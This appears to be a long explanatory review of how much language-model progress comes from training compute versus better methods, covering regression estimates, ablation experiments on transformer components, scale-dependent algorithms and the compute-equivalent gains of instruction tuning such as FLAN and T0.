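Here y is the score, corrected for guessing, and the left-hand side is the log-odds of that score. C is training compute. The models are divided into three periods, and δ is shared by all models from the same period. The term ν is shared by all models from the same developer, and the residual ε is specific to each model. The estimate of βc is 0.789, so ten times more compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

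Dividing any of the other terms by βc and raising 10 to the result converts it into an equivalent amount of compute. Relative to the first period, δ in the last period is 0.692, so shared progress was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute (10^(0.692 / 0.789)). The midpoints of those two periods are about 19 months apart, so the yearly factor is about 3.5. This is close to several of the earlier estimates, but the regression doesn't show steady progress. δ was already 0.702 in the middle period, so all of the gain came before the last period.

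Developers differ much more. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer, while Microsoft and Nvidia get about 61 times as much. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to show any advantage over small developers. Among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency needs 41 times as much compute as one at the 90th percentile to reach the same score. On a test of hard competition mathematics, this spread rises to 186-fold and shared progress rises to 11-fold.

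Some of Microsoft's and Nvidia's advantage probably comes from the compute used to train other models. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text generated by larger models, and Mertens and colleagues count access to such teacher models as part of a developer's technology.

### The best models and the smallest ones

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. Its share of the score is 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in their last. GPT-4.5 scored 84.6% and Llama 2 70B scored 30.2%, a difference of 2.5 in log-odds. Extra compute contributed 2.9, which is more than the whole improvement. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the developers added 0.3, while the individual term subtracted 1.3.

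Among small models, the result is the opposite. The researchers also tracked the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15%. Google's Flan-UL2 reached that score with 10^23.1 FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached it with 10^21.4, a 50-fold reduction. Using less compute lowered the score by 1.4 in log-odds, but shared progress raised it by 0.7 and the difference between the developers raised it by 0.8. When small developers are included, the reduction is about 8,000-fold.

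These results are compatible because the models were picked in different ways. The highest scorer in each period is usually a model that some developer spent heavily on, so compute differs enormously between the earliest and latest models compared. The smallest model that reaches a fixed score uses little compute by definition, so any improvement must come from something else. The same 7.5-fold shared gain is small beside the 5,000-fold increase in compute in the first comparison and large beside the 50-fold decrease in the second. Mertens and colleagues also suggest that developers can experiment more often with small models.

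The 50-fold figure leaves out some compute. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what remained on 94 billion tokens. The 10^21.4 FLOP covers only the retraining. Training the larger model took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than Google used for Flan-UL2.

### Checking the two endpoints

The frontier result depends heavily on two models, and both are questionable choices.

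Llama 2 70B was not the best model available when Meta released it in July 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about 26 times as much as Llama 2 70B. Starting from Llama 2 70B instead of GPT-4 therefore makes the growth in compute look larger. Mertens and colleagues don't explain this choice, but one possible reason is that MMLU-Pro appeared only in June 2024, after newer versions had largely replaced the original GPT-4.

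The other problem is the compute figure for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Mertens and colleagues took estimates for 16 models from the *Models Table*, a public list that Alan D. Thompson (not the paper's co-author, Neil Thompson) maintains. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is 10^27.6, or about 4 × 10^27, FLOP. This implies that frontier compute grew about 200-fold a year between the two models, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 5-fold. It is also eight times the compute of the largest training run in Epoch AI's records, Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

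The most likely explanation is the way the list counts parameters. For a mixture of experts, it gives total parameters, but the compute formula needs active parameters. Thompson (2026) notes that the two can differ by a factor of ten. If GPT-4.5 is a mixture of experts, as seems likely, the formula overstates its compute by a similar amount. Thompson's estimates of total size can be good, and the list had Grok 3 at 3 trillion parameters months before xAI confirmed that number. But Thompson partly infers a model's size from its benchmark scores, including MMLU-Pro, so using that size to explain the same scores is somewhat circular.

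Epoch AI's list of large models also gives a low-precision figure of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5's compute. In a later analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so at 40% of peak the run would have used 1.2 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

The table shows how these figures change compute's share of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. One column uses the value of βc from all 809 models, and the other uses 0.467, which Mertens and colleagues found for the 61 largest models from major developers.

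| Estimate for GPT-4.5 | Training FLOP | Growth from Llama 2 70B | Compute's share, βc = 0.789 | Compute's share, βc = 0.467 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | 4 × 10^27 | 5,000-fold | 115% | 68% |
| Epoch AI, from chips and days | 1.2 to 5.7 × 10^26 | 160- to 720-fold | 68 to 89% | 40 to 53% |
| Epoch AI, low-precision figure | 6.4 × 10^25 | 80-fold | 59% | 35% |

With the main value of βc, compute still gets most but not all of the credit. Taken literally, GPT-4.5's individual term of −1.3 means that it was about 44 times less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B was by Meta's. This could be true, but an overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute would also produce this result.

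The values in the last column are probably too low. If the data overstate compute for the largest models, the fitted line is too flat at that end and 0.467 is an underestimate. Still, the same 61 models imply that shared progress was equivalent to 51 times more compute rather than 7.5 times, so the split is much less certain than a range of 80 to 90% suggests.

Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without Thompson's 16 estimates. The best model was then DeepSeek-V3, and compute contributed 1.5 of a rise of about 1.8 in log-odds. This result has the same problem. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the active parameters and 6 × 10^25, or 10^25.8, with the total, and the paper uses the higher figure. With the lower figure, compute's contribution drops to about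 0.5, roughly a quarter of the rise. A proper correction would refit the regression with active parameters, which might also change βc.

GPT-4 is a more natural starting point for comparison than Llama 2 70B. GPT-4.5 came out almost two years after GPT-4 and used about 10 times as much pre-training compute, according to tmychow in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. If efficiency grew 3-fold a year, compute and methods each account for about half of the improvement. However, tmychow also used Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how much ten times more compute should improve a model when methods hardly change. GPT-4.5 was at least as good as this estimate predicted, so compute could explain most of the improvement over GPT-4 if the factor of 10 is right.

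### GPT-5 and later models

GPT-5 is hard to reconcile with the view that compute drives frontier progress. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, though it did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. If credit is divided using logarithms, compute's contribution to that step is negative and methods get more than 100% of the credit. Mertens and colleagues could not have detected this, because their data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models. When they added the ten excluded reasoning models, frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute remained the largest factor.

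Epoch AI attributes this to post-training having become a better investment. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. By a rough estimate, new ways of training models to reason then let developers get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. A developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could do equally well by cutting pre-training to $20 million and still spending $2 million on post-training.

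OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the training data and the compute for the necessary experiments, and that competition pushed it to release a model sooner. Including experiments, developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though its final training run took less, since OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

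Like GPT-5, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of at most about 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's figure of 5-fold a year describes the largest training runs, which did not always produce the best models. With 1.6-fold growth, compute gets 30% of the credit if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, and 17% if it improves 10-fold. The split therefore depends on which models' compute one tracks as well as on the rate of algorithmic progress.

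Epoch AI expected this pattern to end. Post-training compute was growing so fast, perhaps 10-fold every four months, that it would soon make up a large part of the total, and further growth would then require bigger training runs. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 and ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index with a score of 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which lists no training compute for it, so the prediction remains hard to check. Company spending on compute is easier to track. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put its yearly growth at 4-fold for Anthropic and 3-fold for OpenAI. But this spending also covers inference and experiments, so it can't be used to determine the size of any one training run.

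### Aschenbrenner's three-way split

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had accounted for this kind of gain in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He divided progress into compute, algorithmic efficiency and "unhobbling", changes that let a model make better use of abilities it already has. Examples include training a base model to act as a chatbot, giving it tools and letting it reason at length. He estimated that compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of 3.2) a year, and so deserved equal credit. He gave no yearly rate for unhobbling.

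Aschenbrenner's factor of 3.2 for algorithmic efficiency is still close to the fitted estimates for pre-training. The same factor for compute is too low for the largest training runs and too high for most of the best models up to 2025. His forecast about unhobbling was better, since reasoning training is the main reason GPT-5 could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute. The gain he expected from unhobbling is hard to compare with the other two, though, because he didn't express it as a rate. The categories also overlap. Reasoning training is a new method, uses training compute, and lets a model use more of what it learned in pre-training.

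## Experiments that remove or add one innovation at a time

We can't tell from records of released models how much better GPT-4 would have been with ten times more compute and the same methods, an example Anson Ho gives in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Studies that rely on these records therefore usually assume that a better method gives the same compute-equivalent gain at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes the same yearly compute saving at 10^21 FLOP as at 10^25 because the team had too little data to test whether it differs.

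Researchers can test the effect of a single innovation by training two models that differ only in that component and comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. An experiment that removes a component or swaps it for an older one is called an ablation.

### Reverting parts of a small transformer

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, retuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and trained the model again. They compared how much compute each model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach. The paper's numbers have changed between versions, and those below come from the latest version unless stated otherwise.

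| Newer component | What it does | Older alternative | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each block | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | Normalization after each block | 1.87 |
| AdamW | Decides how to adjust each parameter after an error | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding | Tells the model where each token stands in the text | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
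| SwiGLU | Transforms the numbers within each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | Normalizes with a simpler formula | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine schedule | Shrinks the learning rate as training goes on | Other schedules | Under 1.05 |

Each of these gains is less than a factor of 2, and multiplying them overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" transformer by reverting four components at once to approximate the original 2017 design. Based on the product of the separate gains, the modern transformer should have been 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro model, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the most widely used kind of recurrent network before transformers. The product of the separate gains was 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

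The likely reason is that the parts of a modern transformer suit one another. Gundlach and colleagues compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T, so the loss from the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Davidson and colleagues suspected in 2023 that combined gains are smaller than the product of the individual gains, and this experiment provides some direct evidence. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because fitted scaling curves give a figure of 1.33 while comparing individual training runs gives 2.7.

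These gains are far too small to explain the 22,000-fold saving that Ho and colleagues inferred from published models. Gundlach and colleagues added rough estimates from other papers for changes they couldn't easily test: factors of 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Multiplying these estimates by 7.9 gives 75.8, about 1/290 of 22,000.

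### A gap that widens with compute

One possible explanation for the missing factor is that some methods help more in larger training runs. Suppose an old method and a new one score equally at 10^18 FLOP, and each tenfold increase in compute beyond that adds 10 points to the old method's score and 15 to the new one's. At 10^20 FLOP, the new method has gained 30 points. The old method needs 10^21 FLOP to gain as much, so the compute-equivalent gain is 10. At 10^22 FLOP, the new method has gained 60 points. The old method needs 10^24 FLOP to match that, so the compute-equivalent gain is now 100.

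The new method in this example is scale-dependent, meaning its compute-equivalent gain changes with training compute. If the two lines had the same slope, one small experiment would be enough to measure the gain.

To look for differences in slope, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to 20 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. They fitted each family's results with

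L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of a perfect model's loss. A larger α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. It was 0.067 for the LSTMs and 0.093 for the modern transformers. As a result, the transformer's advantage widened from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold near the top of the tested range. With these exponents, the gain grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4.

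The Retro transformer had an α of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the changes of the past few years hardly affect the slope. That seems fair within the range they tested, but over the seven orders of magnitude between their small runs and the budgets of 2023, even this small difference in slope would roughly double the gain.

### Correcting the balance of parameters and text

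The other scale-dependent change is a new rule for dividing compute between parameters (N) and training tokens (D). In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should increase training tokens about as fast as parameters, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it.

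Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain without training any models. They took the Chinchilla paper's scaling law, which Ho and colleagues had also built on, as the truth:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

They then compared the loss from the Kaplan split with the lowest loss possible with the same compute. For a run of 10^23 FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens, while the formula's optimum is about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. Splitting compute optimally matches the Kaplan run's loss with only a seventh of the compute. The optimal split reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and saves almost nothing at 10^19.

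Steven Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the mistake did little harm until training runs became very large, and that finding it took many expensive runs. This may be why it lasted two years.

### Extrapolating to 2023

To estimate total progress from 2012 to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is where the long-run trend in training compute stood in 2023. (The largest runs, such as GPT-4's, were well above this trend.) At that scale, the switch from an LSTM to a 2017-style transformer with the Kaplan split is worth a factor of 352. Correcting the split adds 3.7, and all the scale-independent changes that they counted add 2.6:

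352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

With unrounded figures, the total is 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of it and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%. In their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Gundlach and colleagues gave an earlier total about twice as large, 6,930-fold, but a similar share for the two changes, close to 90%.

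The latest total, 3,360, is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. It omits better data and tokenizers, which might close most of that gap. If their estimated gains of 3 and 1.6 multiplied in full, they would raise the total by a factor of 4.8.

But the total is very uncertain because it depends on the difference between two exponents, 0.093 and 0.067, applied over several orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues made this difference 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without holding any measured loss fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The experiments show that two changes could explain most of the historical estimate, but they can't confirm the estimate itself, since almost any plausible number would have fallen within the wider range.

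### Progress relative to what?

If the gains from new methods depend on scale, a yearly rate of algorithmic progress is meaningful only relative to a specified older method. In the earlier example, a developer could adopt the new method once, invent nothing more and increase its training compute from 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. Its efficiency gain over the old method would grow from 10-fold to 100-fold, but a comparison with its own first model would show no improvement in methods.

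Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use increasing amounts of compute. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers, which use the whole network for every token, stays at a factor of 2.

That zero is correct only if mixtures of experts give the same gain at every scale, which is doubtful. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that puts the gain at 7 for 10^22 FLOP and another that puts it at 20 for 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain rises with compute. One commenter discussing a summary by MIT FutureTech, the lab that produced the Origin paper, pointed to an experiment in which the gain was 3 when the model used 1/8 of its network for each token and 6 when it used 1/32.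 Those gains appear only if the developer also trains on three or six times as many tokens per active parameter, so comparisons that keep the amount of text the same would miss them. If these studies are right, scale-dependent methods matter even more than Gundlach and colleagues estimated.

Scale dependence also means that algorithmic progress has been much slower for anyone with a small compute budget. According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a March 2026 essay by one of the paper's authors, an earlier version of the paper implied a gain of only 155-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 1.58-fold a year, for models trained with 10^18 FLOP. Scale dependence is also relevant to whether AI systems could rapidly improve AI without more hardware.

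### Sorting innovations by how much compute they need

Earlier in 2025, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues drew a similar distinction in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* to ask whether restricting access to chips would stop language models from improving. They call an innovation compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps a great deal at high compute but does little or even harms performance at low compute. They classify rotary encoding, layer normalization and FlashAttention (a faster way to run attention on a chip) as compute-independent. They classify the transformer, mixtures of experts and sparse attention, which uses only some of the earlier tokens, as compute-dependent.

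Sanderson and colleagues estimated that the transformer cut the compute needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 20 to 50, based on translation results in the paper that introduced it. The smaller transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train, while a comparable older system took 7.7 × 10^19, or 23 times as much. A larger transformer took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP and did about as well as an older system that took 1.2 × 10^21, or 52 times as much. That older system was an ensemble of several separately trained models, so 52 probably overstates the gain.

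The translation results are a useful check on the extrapolation from tiny LSTMs. Forethought reports that an earlier version of that curve put the transformer's advantage at a factor of about 91 for the amount of compute used in 2017. The translation results suggest a smaller advantage, but not a drastically different one, although translation is a different task and the older systems in the comparison were not all LSTMs.

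Sanderson and colleagues also trained small models at two sizes with nanoGPT, a simple public program for training GPT-2-style models. Compute-independent methods together gave gains of up to 3.5. Compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and roughly matched the baseline in the larger one. The direction of these results fits their classification, but the models were too small for any of the compute-dependent methods to produce a gain. For evidence of large gains at scale, they had to rely on published results, such as those for DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, compared with 30.8 million for Llama 3.1-405B. Better data and many other differences could explain part of that elevenfold gap.

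### Tenfold since 2018?

Byrnes uses the ablations to argue for a much lower rate of progress than most of the estimates from released models. He thinks that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm have probably made training less than 10 times as efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. He reaches this figure by allowing a factor of up to 3 for mixtures of experts, less than 1.5 for five changes in the Origin paper, and another 2 for tricks the paper didn't cover.

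On this view, the 8-month halving time estimated by Ho and colleagues is mostly an effect of growing compute. Developers switched to transformers once, but the advantage over LSTMs kept growing as they trained larger models. A statistical fit that ignores scale dependence miscounts this growing advantage as a series of new innovations.

Amodei's guess of about 4-fold a year needs a different explanation, and Byrnes suspects double counting. For example, a company might buy more chips and see the fraction of peak speed it achieves drop from 60% to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for one another. If its engineers then restore it to 60%, an insider might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider would already have counted it as part of the company's growth in compute. Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, presents this as speculation about what Amodei meant.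 Some readers replied that Amodei was describing the current rate and never claimed that it had held for seven years.

As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small language model project by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. In 2019, training GPT-2 cost about $43,000. Seven years later, nanochat matched its score on CORE, a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, for $73. Byrnes suggests how the 600-fold saving might break down:

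6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (software tuned to the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, so they show only that the low estimate is compatible with the saving. They are still useful for estimating the overall rate. Hardware prices and hardware tuning count as compute, which leaves a factor of 40 for algorithms and data, or 1.7-fold a year.

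*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* does a similar calculation for Karpathy's earlier replication of GPT-2, which cost $672 in 2024. Hardware had become about 10 times cheaper per operation, and Karpathy used about 3 times fewer FLOP. That leaves a factor of 2 to 2.5 for software tuning, close to Byrnes's guess. But the original cost and the number of times OpenAI reused its training text are so uncertain that this factor could easily be several times too high or too low.

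### What the ablations may have missed

In the most detailed reply to Byrnes, a commenter argued that the Origin paper tested only six innovations in a field that has produced more than 40. The commenter's list included several changes in the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, such as ways to spread work evenly among experts and to predict several tokens at once. It also included Muon, a newer optimizer (a rule for adjusting parameters), which the commenter thought was worth a factor of 2 by itself. A member of Gundlach's team replied that these innovations are important but fall outside the paper's period, 2012 to mid-2023. After such comments, Byrnes raised his estimate from 3–5 to 10.

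The same commenter noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, reached a given score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with a tenth of the compute that two openly documented model families needed in 2023. The commenter took this as a sign that companies know a good deal that they don't publish. Byrnes thought better data was just as likely an explanation, since Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books. The comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

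Another reader defended the method that Ho and colleagues used. Their data include many models from after 2018, trained at different dates and with different amounts of compute, so the fit should have found no progress if later models had done no better than earlier ones with the same compute. This argument is correct in principle, but the reader conceded that date and compute rise together so closely in these data that the results are very noisy.

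The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, gives some idea of how much the ablations missed. Anyone can propose a change that trains a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss in less time, on the same data and the same eight chips. Contributors build on the current record, so the history captures combined gains and includes tricks that no academic paper would test. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates from these records that the number of FLOP needed has fallen about 1.6-fold a year since GPT-2. This rate would give a 6.8-fold gain from 2019 to 2023, while the Origin paper's experiments imply only 2.85-fold.

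So the paper probably missed some innovations, though not enough to bring the rate back to 3 or more. Part of the difference may also come from tricks that work only on this benchmark. Keller Jordan, who founded the competition, has warned that some of them are unlikely to work in larger models. But gains were about the same for a medium-sized model as for the small one, which suggests that few if any of the tricks depend strongly on scale.

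Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found even slower progress in published model designs. They took one public recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 FLOP. On a set of fairly easy benchmarks, the recipes improved 3.7-fold over the period (1.24-fold a year) and the datasets 12-fold. These gains, too, did not multiply. Moving from the 2019 pair to the 2025 pair gave about a 15-fold improvement (1.57-fold a year), less than the 44-fold product of the separate gains.

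Patel and Han warn that these experiments undervalue work on models. Many innovations make more compute usable by keeping a large training run from breaking down or running out of memory, but they don't save compute in a small test.

### Larger experiments in 2026

The main weakness of the Origin paper is that its training runs were small. All of them used less than 10^18 FLOP, and those with LSTMs used less than 10^17, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the LSTM curve by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI points out that scale dependence might itself vary with scale.

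The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It describes how the American company Reflection tested changes to its first open-weight model. Its engineers measured each change's compute-equivalent gain at several model sizes, treated differences below 5% as noise and kept a change only if it helped reliably as models grew. They periodically trained a larger model with many changes combined, partly to catch interactions between them. They found little signal in models with fewer than 500 million active parameters, and the largest transformer in the Origin paper's scaling experiments had 29 million parameters. However, Reflection was looking for small gains, and the gap between an LSTM and a transformer is big enough to show up in much smaller models.

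Tuning is an equally serious problem, because researchers spent years finding good settings for transformers of different sizes, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little comparable work on LSTMs. Better LSTM settings might narrow the gap or change its slope. Gundlach and colleagues also trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, which could understate the transformers' advantage, since part of it comes from long passages of text.

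An optimizer's settings can determine whether its measured advantage depends on model size. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), Muon's advantage over AdamW shrinks as models grow. The advantage of a new optimizer called ADANA also shrinks when one of its settings is 0.75, but when that setting is 0.85, the advantage grows with model size and reaches a factor of about 1.4. Other researchers have found that Muon keeps a 1.4-fold gain at every size with the right settings.

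Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) tuned each design separately in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. One design they tested was model growth, which starts with a shallow network and adds layers during training. At 10^20 FLOP, a standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute to reach the same loss as a grown model. They then trained a grown model with 7.4 billion parameters at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, eight times the compute of the largest run used to fit their scaling curve. Its loss matched the curve's prediction, and the compute gain had risen to 1.8 times.

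This is better evidence for scale dependence than the LSTM comparison, because the researchers made a prediction and then tested it at more than a thousand times the highest compute in the Origin paper. It also shows that a change within the transformer can alter the slope, which none of the changes in the Origin paper clearly did. But the effect is modest. Chen and colleagues project a gain of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP, which means that the gain grows by about 12% with each tenfold increase in compute, whereas the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew by about 140%.

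None of these experiments covers post-training, and the Origin paper took its figure for better data from other studies. The experiments therefore leave out a good deal of recent progress. Epoch AI observed in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and methods that help only as compute grows can't explain that improvement.

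## Instruction tuning

All these experiments stop at the base model, which continues a text rather than responding to it. Instruction tuning, usually the first step of post-training, trains the base model further on instructions paired with good responses.

*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2022) contains one such example. The prompt gives a goal, getting a cool sleep on summer days, and two options, keeping a stack of pillow cases in the fridge or in the oven. A base model might well continue with a third option or another goal, because a question like this on the web is often one item in a long list. After instruction tuning, the model should choose the fridge.

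### Training on the response

Wei and colleagues at Google built their training data from 62 public datasets. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that turned its entries into instructions. Some templates reversed the task, so the model had to, for example, write a film review instead of judging whether one was positive. Other developers pay people to write responses or have a stronger model write them, as Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey of Post-Training Scaling in Large Language Models*.

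The training itself works much like pre-training, except that only the response counts towards the loss. For an instruction x and a response of T tokens, y1 to yT, the loss is

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where the sum runs over the response tokens and p is the probability that the model gives to the correct one. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11. The model still reads the instruction, which affects every prediction, but it gets no credit for predicting the instruction's own words. It therefore learns to write answers and not questions.

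### Testing on unfamiliar tasks

Wei and colleagues tested whether instruction tuning improves a model's performance on types of tasks absent from its tuning data. They sorted their datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation or summarization, then tuned a base model of 137 billion parameters on all but one cluster and tested it on the one left out. The tuned model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had solved examples in its prompt. The average score on three unseen clusters rose from 49.9% to 63.5% as the number of training clusters increased from one to seven.

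Tuning took 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens, while pre-training had taken 2.49 trillion. The model has the same number of parameters in both stages, so tuning used about 0.01% as much compute as pre-training.

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar experiment that a larger collaboration ran at about the same time. They tuned an 11-billion-parameter model on prompts by 36 contributors. The resulting model, T0, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from four types of task absent from its training. This test is somewhat stricter than FLAN's because it uses T0's median score across many wordings of each prompt, whereas FLAN's count of 20 uses the wording that did best on separate data.

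The two experiments gave different results for small models. In Google's tests, tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, perhaps because the training tasks used up their limited capacity. Sanh and colleagues saw improvement even at 3 billion parameters. They suggest the difference came from their more varied prompts and from their base model, which had learned to fill in missing words before it learned to continue text. FLAN's recipe therefore seems scale-dependent, with a compute-equivalent gain below 1 in small models, but this may not be true of instruction tuning in general.

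Google then expanded the training data to 1,836 tasks from 473 datasets and used it to tune PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter model. *Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that the tuned model, Flan-PaLM, beat the original by 9.4 percentage points on average. The tuning is often said to have taken about 0.2% of PaLM's pre-training compute. This is 20 times FLAN's share but still consistent with the estimate by Lai and colleagues that all of post-training took less than 1% of training compute before reasoning models.

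Much of the improvement since FLAN came from better data. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tuned the same 3-billion-parameter base model on different collections. The model scored 41.4% on the MMLU exam with the 2021 FLAN data and 50.3% with the 2022 version. Scores on unfamiliar tasks rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training tasks. Removing reversed tasks, like the one about film reviews, lowered the MMLU score from 50.3% to 41.7%.

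### Converting the gains into compute

The method that Davidson and colleagues applied to Toolformer also gives a compute-equivalent gain for T0: divide GPT-3's training compute, about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, by T0's. T0's base model has 11 billion parameters and trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

6 × (1.1 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 7.3 × 10^22 FLOP

The ratio is about 4, so on the datasets where T0 did at least as well, the gain appears to be 4 or more. This is much less than the 16-fold difference in parameters, because GPT-3 trained on only 300 billion tokens. (The formula probably overstates T0's compute by about a factor of two. T0 reads text with one half of its network and writes with the other, so each token passes through only about half of the parameters. Correcting for this would raise the ratio to 8 or 9.)

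A ratio like this also counts any advantage the base model already had as an effect of tuning. We can partly rule this out for T0. On natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, T0 beat GPT-3 but its untuned base model did not.

FLAN's win over GPT-3 doesn't show that instruction tuning is equivalent to any amount of extra training compute. FLAN's base model took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, over six times as much as GPT-3, even though it has fewer parameters. FLAN also beat its own base model on most datasets, which is better evidence that tuning helps.

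When a study compares a model only with its own base model, as with Flan-PaLM, converting the gain into a compute multiplier requires an estimate of how much scores rise with compute. If ten times as much compute would have raised PaLM's average by 20 points, then a gain of 9.4 points is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(9.4/20), or about 3. If it would have added only 10 points, the multiplier is nearly 9. The multiplier also depends on the test. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that learned from human preferences as well as from instructions, Davidson and colleagues estimated a multiplier of more than 3,900 for following instructions, but found no gain on many other language benchmarks.

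### Drawing out abilities or teaching new ones

Instruction tuning can make such a difference with 0.01% of the pre-training compute possibly because the base model already has the abilities and tuning only makes it use them. The FLAN results give some evidence for this. FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when GPT-3 had no solved examples in its prompt, but on only 10 when it had a few. Adding examples to the prompt involves no further training, so GPT-3 must already have been able to do many of the tasks.

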